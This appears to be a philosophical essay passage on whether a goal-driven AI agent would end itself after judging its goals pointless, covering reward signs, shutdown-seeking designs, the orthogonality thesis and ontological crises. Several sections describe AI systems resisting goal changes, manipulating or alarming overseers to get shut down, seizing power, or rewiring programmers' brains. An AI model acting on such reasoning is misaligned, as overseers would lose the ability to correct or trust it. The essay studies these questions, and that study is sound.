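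Both proofs assume that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't zero. Martin and colleagues exclude situations where this is false because the agent then has no interesting decision to make. But an agent that gets a reward of zero whatever it does never has such an action, so the theorem about seeking death doesn't apply to it. This agent is the closest thing in their framework to one whose goals are all pointless. Living and dying are both worth zero to it, so they tie, as they do for an agent with a constant utility function.

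The chance of death can also outweigh a higher reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe a "perilous" environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50 per cent chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. The first step's reward counts for half its value, the second step's for a quarter, and so on. Always taking the safe action is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always taking the risky one is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ...) = 2/3, so the agent prefers the safe action. If the rewards were −1 and −2 instead, the safe action would be worth −1 and the risky one −2/3. The agent would then choose the risky action despite its larger penalty, because death would probably soon put an end to the penalties.

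### Why adding a constant to every reward changes the decision

Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.1 at every step it runs. Its discount factor is 0.9, so each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Running forever is then worth −0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) = −0.1 × 10 = −1. Death is worth 0, so the agent does better to end itself. If its designers add 0.2 to every reward, raising it to +0.1 a step, running forever is worth +1 and the agent does better to stay alive.

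This is consistent with the rule that adding a constant to a utility function never changes an agent's choices. That rule applies when the same amount is added to every outcome, and an outcome here is a whole run of the agent. Adding 0.2 to each step's reward adds 2 to a run that goes on forever, 0.542 to a run that ends after three steps, and nothing to a run that ends at once. The designers have therefore given the agent a bonus for living longer, which may well change its choice.

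The decision stays the same if they add 0.2 to the reward for being dead as well.

| | Original rewards | 0.2 a step added while running | 0.2 a step added while running and when dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| End at once | 0 | 0 | +2 |

In the last column, both options have gained 2, and ending is still better by 1. But in AIXI, the value of death comes from a gap in the probabilities, so it stays at zero when the designers change the other rewards. Martin and colleagues note that death is the worst possible outcome for the agent if rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best if they run from −1 to 0. In most models of reward-driven agents, designers could choose between those two ranges for convenience.

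Multiplying the rewards by a positive number, by contrast, does not change the agent's choice. If the agent received −0.2 a step instead of −0.1, running forever would be worth −2, and death would still be better.

Discounting can also fix the value of leaving the game at zero, though less obviously. According to ArtInt, a discount factor of 0.9 can stand for a 10 per cent chance that the agent leaves at each step. The agent in the example then lasts ten steps on average, which again gives a total of −1. But this works only if leaving is worth nothing. If leaving were worth −5, the agent's expected total would be much lower than −1.

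The result about seeking death also depends on treating the missing probability as death. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong arguments that a hypothesis tends to run out of predictions when the agent is likely to die. They suggest that the missing probability could instead represent ignorance about what happens next. A cautious agent could respond to that ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest reward in the environment is zero, the worst future is an endless series of zeros, which is worth the same as death. With negative rewards, the two interpretations give different values. Suppose the agent now gets −0.1 a step but could get as little as −0.5. An action after which its hypotheses predict nothing is worth 0 if the missing probability means death, and −0.5 × 10 = −5 if the agent assumes the worst. Carrying on is worth −1, so the cautious agent carries on. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge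 that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism, so this reading is an alternative to the death interpretation and doesn't refute it.

### What an agent learns from surviving

AIXI doesn't know in advance how dangerous its environment is, and it can't learn this by dying. Suppose it finds two hypotheses equally likely, one that the environment is safe and one that it has a 10 per cent chance of dying at every step. The hypotheses are otherwise identical. The probability of still running after ten steps is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, under the dangerous hypothesis and 1 under the safe one. If the agent does survive those ten steps, it should think it about 26 per cent likely that the environment is dangerous. After 50 steps, the figure is about half of one per cent.

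The agent's confidence that it will survive grows in this way even if the environment is dangerous, because only its own death could be evidence against it. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it actually takes, goes to zero over time, whatever the true chance is. AIXI need not come to think itself immortal, because it can still believe that actions it never takes would kill it. If it always avoids walking off a cliff, for example, it gets no evidence about whether it would survive the fall.

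An agent with negative rewards would presumably become overconfident in the same way. If it issued a shutdown command that worked only some of the time and found itself still running, it would have reason to think the command did nothing. After enough failures, it might stop using the command and try to make its rewards less negative instead. So even an agent for which death is the best outcome may keep running for a long time.

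### Bad exits and early endings

Students of AI often meet a simpler version of this problem in the grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Czech Technical University's *Grid-world ad Russell* describes an agent that moves around a small grid until it reaches one of two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes to one side. The agent also receives a fixed reward on every ordinary square, and its best policy depends on that reward. University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* groups the possibilities under headings that include "When life is painful", "When life is only slightly dreary" and "When life is good".

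If the penalty for each step is large enough, the agent should head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. Suppose that moves always succeed, and that the agent is one move from the bad exit, worth −1, and two moves from the good one, worth +1. If each move has a reward of −c, the agent's total is −1 − c at the bad exit and 1 − 2c at the good one. When c is 0.1, the totals are −1.1 and +0.8, so it takes the good exit. When c is 3, they are −4 and −5, so it takes the bad one. The totals are equal when c is 2. In AIMA-exercises' *Exercise 17.7*, students have to find all such thresholds for the full grid, where the risk of slipping sideways makes the calculation harder. The hint is that the value of any fixed policy varies linearly with the reward, as it does in this small example.

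An agent that takes the bad exit does so because every additional step makes things worse, even though it still values the good exit 2 points more. If steps carry no penalty, it has no reason to hurry and can take a long detour to avoid slipping into the bad exit. If steps earn a reward, it may do best never to leave. In one exercise from AIMA-exercises' *Making Complex Decisions*, students calculate how an agent would divide its time among the squares if it followed such a policy forever.

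Programs trained by reward have behaved in this way. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues studied programs that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, tries to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and the learner gets more reward the better it fools the discriminator. Researchers had several formulas for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. Some gave only positive rewards and others only negative ones, but the end of a run counted as zero in all of them, usually without anyone having chosen that value.

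Learners given positive rewards put off finishing their tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues give the example of a task that an expert completes in two moves. With a discount factor of 0.99, copying the expert earns the learner about 0.77. If the learner instead goes back to the start after the first move and then repeats the expert's route, it earns about 1.06, although the backward move earns almost nothing. In another test, they used an untrained discriminator that gave every action the same positive reward. The learner, a simulated hopping robot called Hopper, still reached about a third of the expert's score. The reward contained no information about the expert, but the robot earned more the longer it kept going, which is much of what the expert does well in this task.

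Under one widely used formula, by contrast, rewards tended to be negative early in training, when the discriminator could easily tell the learner from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly ended their runs early to avoid further penalties instead of trying to imitate the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this termination bias. In its experiments, a learner with always-negative rewards failed at tasks where a run could end in several ways.

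Kostrikov and colleagues addressed the problem by having the program learn the value of a run's end from the expert's behaviour, instead of treating it as zero. This corresponds in practice to the last column of the table above. A simulated robot arm trained this way quickly learned to imitate human demonstrations, but it failed completely without the change when rewards were always positive, even with 600 demonstrations.

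These experiments are good evidence that the sign of the reward can affect whether a trained program seeks or avoids an ending. They are weaker evidence about self-termination, because training normally continues with another run after one ends in the simulator. There is also no reason to think the programs had judged whether imitation was worthwhile.

### An agent with no state for being switched off

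In all of these models, the end of the run has a value, even if nobody chose that value deliberately. But some models don't represent every way a run can end. For example, a program that learns to balance a pole on a moving cart may model only the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle, and its only actions are to push the cart left or right. Nothing in its model corresponds to somebody switching off the computer. This doesn't imply that the program is indifferent to being switched off, or that it should expect a reward of zero from it.

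The program has no ranking that includes being switched off, so it is probably best described as having no attitude to it at all, just as a chess program has no attitude to rain. It isn't indifferent, because indifference would require such a ranking. "Preferential gap" is a closer description, but it still suggests that the program has compared the options.

The question is harder for a much more capable agent that has trained on the same task, has worked out that it is running on a computer, and sees a way of getting someone to turn the computer off. Its choice depends on how it calculates. Suppose it adds up rewards over the futures it can predict, as AIXI does, and some action has a 50 per cent chance of getting the computer switched off but otherwise changes nothing. If carrying on is worth +1, the action is worth 0.5, so the agent avoids it. If carrying on is worth −1, the action is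 worth −0.5, so the agent takes it. The agent has no explicit state for being switched off, but it acts as if being switched off were worth zero.

Other methods give different answers. One that Wyeth and Hutter mention, Solomonoff normalisation, roughly means ignoring any hypothesis that has stopped making predictions and scaling up the rest until their probabilities add up to one. The agent would then consider only the futures in which the computer stayed on. The action would be worth the same as carrying on, so the agent would neither seek nor avoid it. If the action were certain to get the computer switched off, no probabilities would be left to scale up, and the method would give no answer.

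Better reasoning wouldn't tell the agent which method to use. An agent that wants to keep the pole up for as long as possible could play every game identically to one that wants never to drop it. But if somebody offered to switch off the computer while the pole was upright, accepting would deprive the first agent of something it wanted and guarantee the second agent's success. Their scores can't show which agent has the right attitude to being switched off, because the game doesn't test that. An agent needs goals that extend beyond the game to have a preference about being switched off.

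### Ending itself for the sake of a goal

An agent whose goals extend to the outside world may have an ordinary instrumental reason to end itself if its existence gets in the way of those goals. For example, a robot might guard a vault of rare seeds and want as many as possible to survive, while heat from its motors warms the vault. If it shuts down, 900 seeds will survive, compared with 600 if it stays on. Assuming that it can't leave the vault, cool it or run at lower power, the robot should shut down, and it should do so permanently if any restart would warm the seeds again.

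The robot's goal gives it a reason to shut down because running harms that goal. If the robot were merely useless, so that 900 seeds would survive whether or not it was running, its goal would give it no reason to prefer either option. Defenders of the argument from pointlessness must claim that uselessness is enough reason for an agent to end itself, because an agent with pointless goals can't harm them by existing.

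An agent might also end itself for fear of what it could become. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020), a paper mainly about why machines might change their own goals, opens with a fictional story about a machine that considers doing so. The machine once cared only about paperclips but has changed itself to care about people as well. It worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism that will change it back. It doesn't remember doing this, but its earlier self could have tampered with its memories. The machine spends a good deal of computing power searching for the mechanism and briefly considers destroying itself, but decides that the risk is too small to justify it.

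The story gives no figures, but suppose the machine assigns a utility of 100 to a future in which it keeps its present values, −200 to one in which it changes back, and 60 to one in which it has destroyed itself. If the chance of changing back is p, carrying on has an expected utility of 100 × (1 − p) − 200 × p, or 100 − 300p. Destroying itself is better only if this is below 60, so p must be above about 13 per cent. At 1 per cent, carrying on has an expected utility of 97. Finding the hidden mechanism would be better still, since it would remove the danger without the machine having to destroy itself.

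Ending itself could be rational for a goal-driven agent because, as Bostrom points out, protecting its goals can matter more than protecting itself. A machine that would otherwise come to love paperclips judges that future by its present values, and by those values it is a disaster. An agent that thought its present values were pointless would not have this reason to prevent them from changing.

### Building an agent that wants to be shut down

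The most direct way to get an agent to end itself is to make this its final goal, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of an AI that has to open a safe to reach its shutdown button. They call the approach beneficial goal misalignment, because the AI's goal is useful to people only when designers put obstacles in the way. Martin and colleagues had already suggested that an agent with negative rewards could act as a tripwire, destroying itself once it was competent enough to do so. They conceded that such an agent would itself be a safety risk and that a relatively safe way for it to destroy itself would be hard to design.

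Goldstein and Robinson think that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it as bringing the AI's use of computing power below some threshold, and train the AI by giving it a large reward whenever it pressed a shutdown button. But the AI might come to care about pressing the button rather than about shutting down. It would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. Rewarding every press might also make the AI want to shut down as many times as possible rather than end itself.

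A shutdown goal gives an agent less reason to entrench itself than a goal such as making a thousand paperclips. The paperclip agent can keep checking its count after it has succeeded, but an agent that has shut down can't check anything. An agent with a shutdown goal also can't mistakenly believe that it has succeeded, because any agent that is still thinking can be sure that it exists, a point Goldstein and Robinson borrow from Descartes. This argument assumes that shutting down means ceasing to exist. An AI that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop anyone from disabling it permanently while it was off.

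The main objection comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who warned that an AI of this kind would manipulate people into shutting it down. It might, for instance, behave as alarmingly as possible until somebody switched it off. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the designers could then start again with a better arrangement, such as a slow shutdown, in which people who notice bad behaviour reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off. The AI would then get closer to its goal by doing its work than by frightening people. They add that a decisive objection would have to show that no arrangement can work. That seems to ask too much of the critics, because a capable AI might do a lot of damage the first time it tried to alarm someone, and anyone about to switch it on would want evidence that the arrangement does work.

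A worse possibility is that the AI would fear failing at its first attempt and never getting another. Goldstein and Robinson accept that this might lead it to disempower humanity before it tried to shut down. They think a straightforward attempt would be more reliable, since people who noticed the AI trying to seize power might block it from shutting down. They add that people could also respond by letting it shut down at once. They also worry about an AI that regards all its copies as a single individual and tries to destroy the whole world to make sure none remains. Until it succeeds, an agent that wants to end itself needs its abilities as much as any other agent does. It may even resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

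Each agent in this section ends itself, or considers doing so, because of something it values, not because its goals are pointless. The vault robot shuts down for the sake of the seeds, and Miller and colleagues' machine considers destroying itself for the sake of its new values. If nothing mattered to these agents any more, they would lose their reason to end themselves. Even the AI built to want shutdown would have no reason to press the button once it stopped caring whether it was on or off.

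## Could a rational agent come to judge its own final goals pointless?

Step 2 of the argument for self-termination requires an agent to conclude that all of its final goals are pointless. To do this, the agent needs a standard to judge them by. An instrumental goal such as boiling water becomes pointless when it stops being useful, but a final goal can't become pointless in this way.

An agent could judge its goal by the goal itself, and most goals pass that test. An agent that wants only paperclips prefers whichever future has more of them. It may know that humans would find a universe full of paperclips pointless, but it does not judge its goal by human standards. Miller and colleagues ask readers to imagine that such an agent is about to turn their bodies into paperclips but will hear their objections first. Readers could save themselves only by finding a mistake in its arithmetic or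 by showing that sparing them would eventually lead to more paperclips.

An agent could also judge one final goal by another. Someone who wants to be a chess champion and a good parent may decide that the chess is pointless compared with the children. But this always leaves at least one final goal in place, and step 2 requires the agent to judge all of them pointless. The remaining possibility is that the agent judges its goals by a standard that doesn't depend on what it wants, such as facts about what is really worthwhile. If there are such facts, the agent might discover that none of its goals is worthwhile. The dispute is largely about whether an intelligent agent would have to discover this, and whether it would care.

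### Intelligence and final goals

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use all these skills to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about intelligence, which he keeps separate from rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom takes no position, but points out that the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, there might be moral facts that every fully rational agent would grasp and act on, and an extremely intelligent agent might still miss them.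 So the thesis leaves open whether a fully rational agent, in this demanding sense, would find its goals pointless, but it does rule out inferring this from the agent's intelligence alone.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower version of the thesis, which excludes goals that are too complex for an agent to use and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. One of its arguments uses an oracle, an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. An ordinary program with some goal could query the oracle about what each available action would lead to, then choose the action that best serves its goal. The combined system would be superintelligent and would pursue the program's goal. If somebody asked this oracle whether paperclips matter, it might correctly answer that they don't. A program whose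 goal was to make paperclips would not use that answer and would keep querying the oracle about how to make more.

Armstrong even allows for goals that are logically impossible. An agent could aim to disprove, within classical logic, the rule that "P" and "if P then Q" together imply "Q". It would quickly realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally tried to do. An agent can therefore keep a goal that it has no chance of achieving.

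These arguments show that intelligent agents with strange goals could exist. They don't show that an agent would keep its goals as it became more intelligent, and Armstrong says he isn't trying to prove that goals and intelligence vary freely over time. But he does argue against the view that all superintelligent agents would converge on the same few goals. Builders who wanted an AI to keep a particular goal would do everything they could to stop that goal from drifting, and anyone who expects convergence has to explain why the builders would always fail, even with advance warning. Anyone who thinks every sufficiently intelligent agent would find its goals pointless has to explain the same thing, whereas the claim that some agents would is much easier to defend.

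### The pill

A common thought experiment explains why an agent would try to keep its goals. Somebody offers a peaceful man a pill that will make him want to kill people. He knows he would be good at it and enjoy it. If he counts each death as −1 and expects that he would kill ten people, taking the pill is worth −10 to him and refusing it is worth 0, so he refuses. If he took the pill, he might later regard the ten deaths as a great success, but he decides using the values he has now.

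Now suppose the pill would make him indifferent to everything. He wouldn't hurt anyone, but if he is a doctor who expects to save thirty more lives, he would no longer save them, so he should refuse this pill as well.

Some lines of thought might work like the second pill. If an agent foresaw that reading a certain philosopher would leave it indifferent to everything, its present goals would give it a reason not to read that philosopher. Free information normally can't make an agent's decisions worse on average, but that assumes the agent will use the information to pursue the same goals. Bostrom adds that an agent need not value knowledge for its own sake.

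This reasoning applies only to changes that an agent foresees and can prevent. A hardware fault, or a conversation it expected to be harmless, could alter its goals. An agent might also welcome some changes because its present goals favour them. Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child without being especially fond of children, and who correctly predict that they will come to love the child for its own sake. An agent might also have the final goal of becoming compassionate, or might delete part of its utility function because storing it uses more resources than it is ever likely to be worth.

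### Why an agent might refuse to become more intelligent

The same reasoning could lead an agent to avoid improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) argues that an AI able to build a more capable version of itself might decline, because the new version might have different goals and would be better at achieving them.

The danger arises because an AI may learn goals that differ from the ones its trainers reward. Salib describes a program that learned to open chests in a virtual world where chests always outnumbered keys. In a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Salib imagines an AI that makes paperclips by bending metal and comes to value the bending. Its more capable successor trains on the same reward, discovers that casting is faster, and comes to value casting. This would please the people who wanted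 paperclips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted. It couldn't easily pass on its goal of bending metal, because its goals are spread across billions of parameters that it doesn't know how to interpret.

Salib expects AIs to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to make the improved versions share their goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, "at least if AIs have their way." That qualification matters because people can keep building better systems whatever the existing ones prefer. The prediction also depends on his ranking of the three abilities by difficulty. He supports the ranking with the reasonable argument that an agent has to understand how goals can differ before it can improve itself on purpose.

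If greater intelligence tends to make agents find their goals pointless, an agent that suspected this would have Salib's reason not to make itself more intelligent. But an agent that can't interpret its own goals might also be wrong about what they are. For example, the program in the virtual world might decide that opening chests was pointless but keep collecting keys, because that was its actual goal.

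### Changing goals to get a better deal

Miller and colleagues argue that an agent surrounded by powerful rivals will probably change its own utility function. They say a rational agent should do so if and only if it expects the change to leave it better off by its current function. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one visibly alters itself so that it would hate to receive less than $80, the other will probably settle for $20. Pretending would not work if the other agent could inspect its code. In another example, a paperclip maker expects to meet enemies, so it makes itself detest green paperclips. The enemies then produce green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having more paperclips.

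Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which says that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in any environment. They accept a weaker version, which says that the two can be combined in some environment. The standard view can accommodate most of their argument, since Bostrom himself lists social signalling among the reasons for an agent to change its goals. The agent still judges the change by its present goals, as the man with the pill did.

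A series of such changes can still turn an agent against its original goal. In another of their examples, a paperclip maker allies with a thumbtack maker, and both change their utility functions to weight the two products equally. They then meet a more powerful agent that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it demands that they adopt its preferences. Suppose fighting would leave 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, while giving in would leave no paperclips and 300 thumbtacks. With half the weight on each product, fighting is worth 100 and giving in is worth 150, so they give in. The former paperclip maker now hates paperclips, although it approved each change at the time. Miller and colleagues suggest that, to prevent this, it should have made the first change only if it also bound itself to refuse any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function.

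The agent never found paperclips pointless. An agent might even make itself indifferent to everything for the sake of a goal. If a blackmailer threatened to destroy its paperclips, it could visibly stop caring about anything, so that the blackmailer would have nothing to gain by continuing. This would make sense if it made the paperclips safer and the agent didn't expect to make many more. The agent would then be as indifferent as a nihilist, but not because it had discovered anything about the value of paperclips.

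### Would it notice that its goal was a mistake?

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) thinks that an intelligent machine would correct a badly specified goal. The nanny is a hypothetical AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness. It decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure, and the programmers protest that this isn't what they meant. Loosemore argues that the machine can't coherently treat its conclusion as beyond question, because it knows that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that it has to cut its searches short. He expects it to redesign itself so that its decisions depend on many weak constraints, and no single statement of a goal can cause such a large mistake.

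Loosemore jokes that a machine with this contradiction in its design would "blow a logical fuse" on its first day. That sounds like the collapse Yudkowsky predicted for his Interim logic, but Loosemore expects the machine to repair itself rather than shut down.

In a reply that Loosemore quotes, Yudkowsky says people tend to imagine an AI as a ghost in the machine that reads its own code and can overrule any instructions it dislikes. There is no such ghost, so the AI will reject part of its code only if some other part leads it to. Loosemore answers that no ghost is necessary, because programmers could add code that checks the machine's goals against their intentions. Yudkowsky thinks such checks are a good idea, but warns that a machine told to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds it odd that a machine told to consult its programmers would rewire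 their brains first. The objection is fair if the machine must ask before acting, but not if its goal is only that the programmers end up satisfied.

Whether the nanny would correct itself seems to depend on what its goal is. If it wants people to be happy and believes that the drip will achieve this, a reminder that it makes mistakes should persuade it to check. If it just wants dopamine levels to be high, it has made no mistake about the drip, and the programmers' intentions give it no reason to change. Loosemore's argument works for an agent that treats its goals as conclusions it could have got wrong. Even then, the agent would end up with a better goal and still have a reason to continue existing.

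### Do goals need reasons?

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, claims that an agent with a general understanding of the world, including itself, may revise even its final goal. Such an agent would understand what goals are. In his view, a goal gets its authority from a value it serves, and a goal that serves no value is "irrelevant and moot." The agent would therefore adopt the goal its makers gave it only if that goal seemed valid in light of values it recognised. Totschnig considers four theories of where values come from: the objective world, reason itself, the agent's evolution and the agent's own will. He expects a general AI to change its original goal under any of these theories.

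This is probably the most promising support for step 2. Each of the four theories supplies a source of value, but a nihilist would say there is none. If the agent came to agree, none of its goals would have any authority on Totschnig's account. Totschnig himself expects the agent to find new goals rather than end up with none.

A defender of the standard view can reply that Totschnig is describing instrumental goals. If an agent wants paperclips only because they serve some value, promoting that value is its real final goal. If that value needs support from a further value, the chain of justification either never ends or stops at something the agent values without further support. An agent might also understand Totschnig's theory without using it to make decisions, just as an atheist can be an expert on theology. Whether understanding alone could motivate the agent is a separate dispute about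 reason and desire.

Humans provide some evidence on the evolutionary theory, because learning where their goals came from seems to have left those goals largely intact. Salib points out that people have learned that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires helped their ancestors reproduce, yet this hasn't led them to put reproduction above everything else. He doubts that many would give up the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20 per cent more fertile.

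Totschnig replies that people sometimes reorient their lives because they have come to see the source of value differently. Someone might, for example, leave a political cause to devote herself to her family. The standard explanation is that human minds are too muddled to have a final goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes the mind similarly but does not treat this as a defect. The paper attributes an organism's sense of good and bad to many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and which no single utility function can replace. In such an organism, what looks like reason overcoming desire may be one desire overcoming another. A monk who gives up food and sex may have escaped the pursuit of pleasure, or he may have learned to enjoy self-denial.

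If artificial agents turn out to have equally mixed goals, they will have no single goal by which to judge a change, so the example of the pill will fit them less well, but they will also have more goals to lose.

Totschnig also argues that an agent's understanding of its goal depends on its understanding of the world. In an example he takes from a 2017 paper by Steve Petersen, a paperclip-making agent has used up all the paper and all the people who might have clipped it, and has to decide whether a bent piece of wire is still a paperclip. If it decided that it wasn't, it would have no reason to turn the whole universe into bent wire. Precise technical definitions help only up to a point, because they rely on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Somebody told today to collect phlogiston, which chemists once believed burning materials gave off, could give up or try to work out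 what the chemists would have wanted if they had known about oxygen. The standard view doesn't have to deny any of this, and Totschnig quotes a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book that accepts the possibility.

### When the thing an agent values does not exist

An agent can lose a goal without any change in its values if its ontology, or model of what the world contains, changes. Its utility function may refer to things that aren't in the new model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The agent defines temperature by the movement of atoms, but then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms at all. It can't tell which outcomes are better until it can translate its goal into the new model. De Blanc calls this problem an ontological crisis.

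De Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into a state in the old one, or into several old states with a probability for each. The new state's utility is then the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities. To find a good translation, he looks for a pair of mappings, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other. The agent should be able to translate its situation into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get roughly what the new model would have predicted. The two models should also predict roughly the same observations. He measures the remaining disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and searches for the mappings that minimize it.

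De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then learns it has five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and matched the new middle square with each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end was therefore worth 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. If the old squares had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 from left to right, the new ones would be worth about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large models.

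The corridor still has a right-hand end, so the agent's goal survives. By contrast, a robot chaplain whose utility is the number of souls it saves might become certain that there are no souls. Its utility would then be zero whatever it did, so all its options would tie, including switching itself off. If its designers had told it to maximise the *proportion* of souls saved, its utility would be zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it could not rank its options at all.

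This happens only if the robot is certain that souls do not exist. If it thinks there is one chance in a thousand that souls exist, and that it would save 500 of them by preaching, then preaching has an expected utility of 0.5, while switching itself off has an expected utility of 0. The robot should therefore keep preaching, even though it is almost sure that preaching achieves nothing.

Alternatively, the robot could translate its goal into its new model. In the old model, the soul made a person kind or cruel and also survived death. In the new model, the brain makes a person kind or cruel, and nothing survives death. A translation based on character would have the robot care about people's characters. A translation based on survival after death might fail, because nothing in the new model corresponds to the difference between a saved soul and a damned one. It might match every state of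 the new model with the same even mixture of "saved" and "damned". If these were worth 1 and 0, every outcome would be worth 0.5, and the robot would again have a constant utility function.

The chaplain's designers could also have given it a fallback goal, such as relieving pain if there are no souls. Miller and colleagues mention an agent that wants one thing if a mathematical conjecture is false and another if it is true. This agent doesn't need to change its utility function when it learns the answer, because the function already covers both cases. The same is true of a chaplain with a fallback goal. The table gives invented utilities for the chaplain's options in a world without souls.

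| Course of action | Souls saved | Translated goal: better characters | Fallback goal: less pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep preaching | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Nurse the sick | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot keeps preaching with the translated goal and becomes a nurse with the fallback. Its options tie only in the first column.

A robot without a fallback goal would have little reason to give itself one. While it still believes in souls, it judges every change by the number of souls saved, and in a world without souls that number is zero whichever fallback it chooses. It also has a reason to avoid a fallback, since it might someday wrongly conclude that there were no souls and stop saving them to nurse the sick instead. If it already had a fallback and was confident that souls existed, it might delete the fallback to save storage. Once it discovers that there are no souls,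 its utility function is constant, so it has no reason to adopt a new goal. The fallback would have to come from its designers or from something else it already cared about.

An agent like AIXI avoids the crisis because its goal concerns only the rewards it perceives, and a change in its model of the world doesn't change what counts as a reward. If it had been rewarded for preaching and then discovered that there are no souls, the discovery would matter to it only as evidence about whether the rewards would continue. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and the agent might manipulate its rewards instead of producing the effects they want.

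He suggests that designers study how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes. People who stop believing in souls generally still care about their families and about whether they are good people. Some may have translated an old religious value, while others may be relying on values they had all along, and they might not be able to say which.

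## Can reason alone supply a wish to stop, or to go on?

David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that reason by itself moves nobody to act. If he is right, an agent that has lost its goals can still reason, but reasoning alone won't make it stop, contrary to what a defender of self-termination might hope. In Hume's example, a merchant adds up what he owes someone only because he wants to know what sum will pay the debt. Experience can also teach people which causes have which effects, but learning that one thing leads to another won't move them if they care about neither.

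Hume thinks passions move people to act. Weltman explains in *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* that Hume uses the word "passion" broadly, for emotions, feelings and desires. Reason can show a hungry person the way to the shop, but it can't make someone go if the trip would satisfy none of their desires.

Hume then argues that reason can't hold anyone back either. Only a contrary motive can oppose a desire, and anything that can supply such a motive could also move a person by itself. Since reason can't move anyone by itself, it can't oppose a desire. If both claims are right, an agent with reason but no passions has no motive to continue or to stop.

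In a later restatement of his view that reason alone can't motivate action, Hume holds that facts that excite neither desire nor aversion can't be a motive, whether or not anyone knows them. An agent could therefore be right that its goals are pointless and still do nothing about it if their pointlessness didn't bother it.

Hume argues that reason alone cannot oppose a desire, but he accepts that it can remove one that depends on a false belief. Someone who longs for a fruit because it looks delicious will stop longing for it on learning that it tastes of nothing. They become indifferent to the fruit, but they don't gain a desire to throw it away. Similarly, an agent that discovers something about its goals might lose its motive for continuing without gaining a motive for ending itself.

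Hume argued that people mistake some passions for reason because those passions are so calm. One of his examples is the love of life, so anyone who finds it obvious that a logical agent would preserve itself may be relying on this passion. A dislike of futility, which Hume doesn't mention, could be just as calm, and people who feel it might easily mistake it for logic.

Weltman points out that later philosophers have found two questions in Hume's claim: whether people need a passion to be moved to act, and whether they need one to have a reason to act. Someone who doesn't care about strangers might have a reason to warn one who is about to fall off a cliff, even if nothing moves them to do it. A defender of self-termination could likewise say that an agent without passions has a reason to end itself. This would support the claim that the agent ought to end itself, but not the prediction that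 it would.

### What happens by default

An agent with no motive to stop or continue may still be more likely to do one than the other, depending on how it works. A running program continues until something halts it, such as an instruction, a fault or a power cut. It doesn't need a reason to continue, so losing one won't halt it. But an agent that has to choose each action afresh may do nothing if it finds no reason for the next one.

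Many artificial agents would have a main program that runs in a loop and selects an action on each pass. If the agent has no reason to select anything, it may do nothing while the loop keeps running. To switch itself off, it would have to select shutdown.

Suppose three cleaning robots have all concluded, by the same flawless reasoning, that their goals are pointless. They differ only in what their programs do when they have no reason to choose an action.

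| Default when there is no reason to select an action | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last action | The robot polishes the same patch of floor |
| Wait a second and check again | The robot stands still but stays on |
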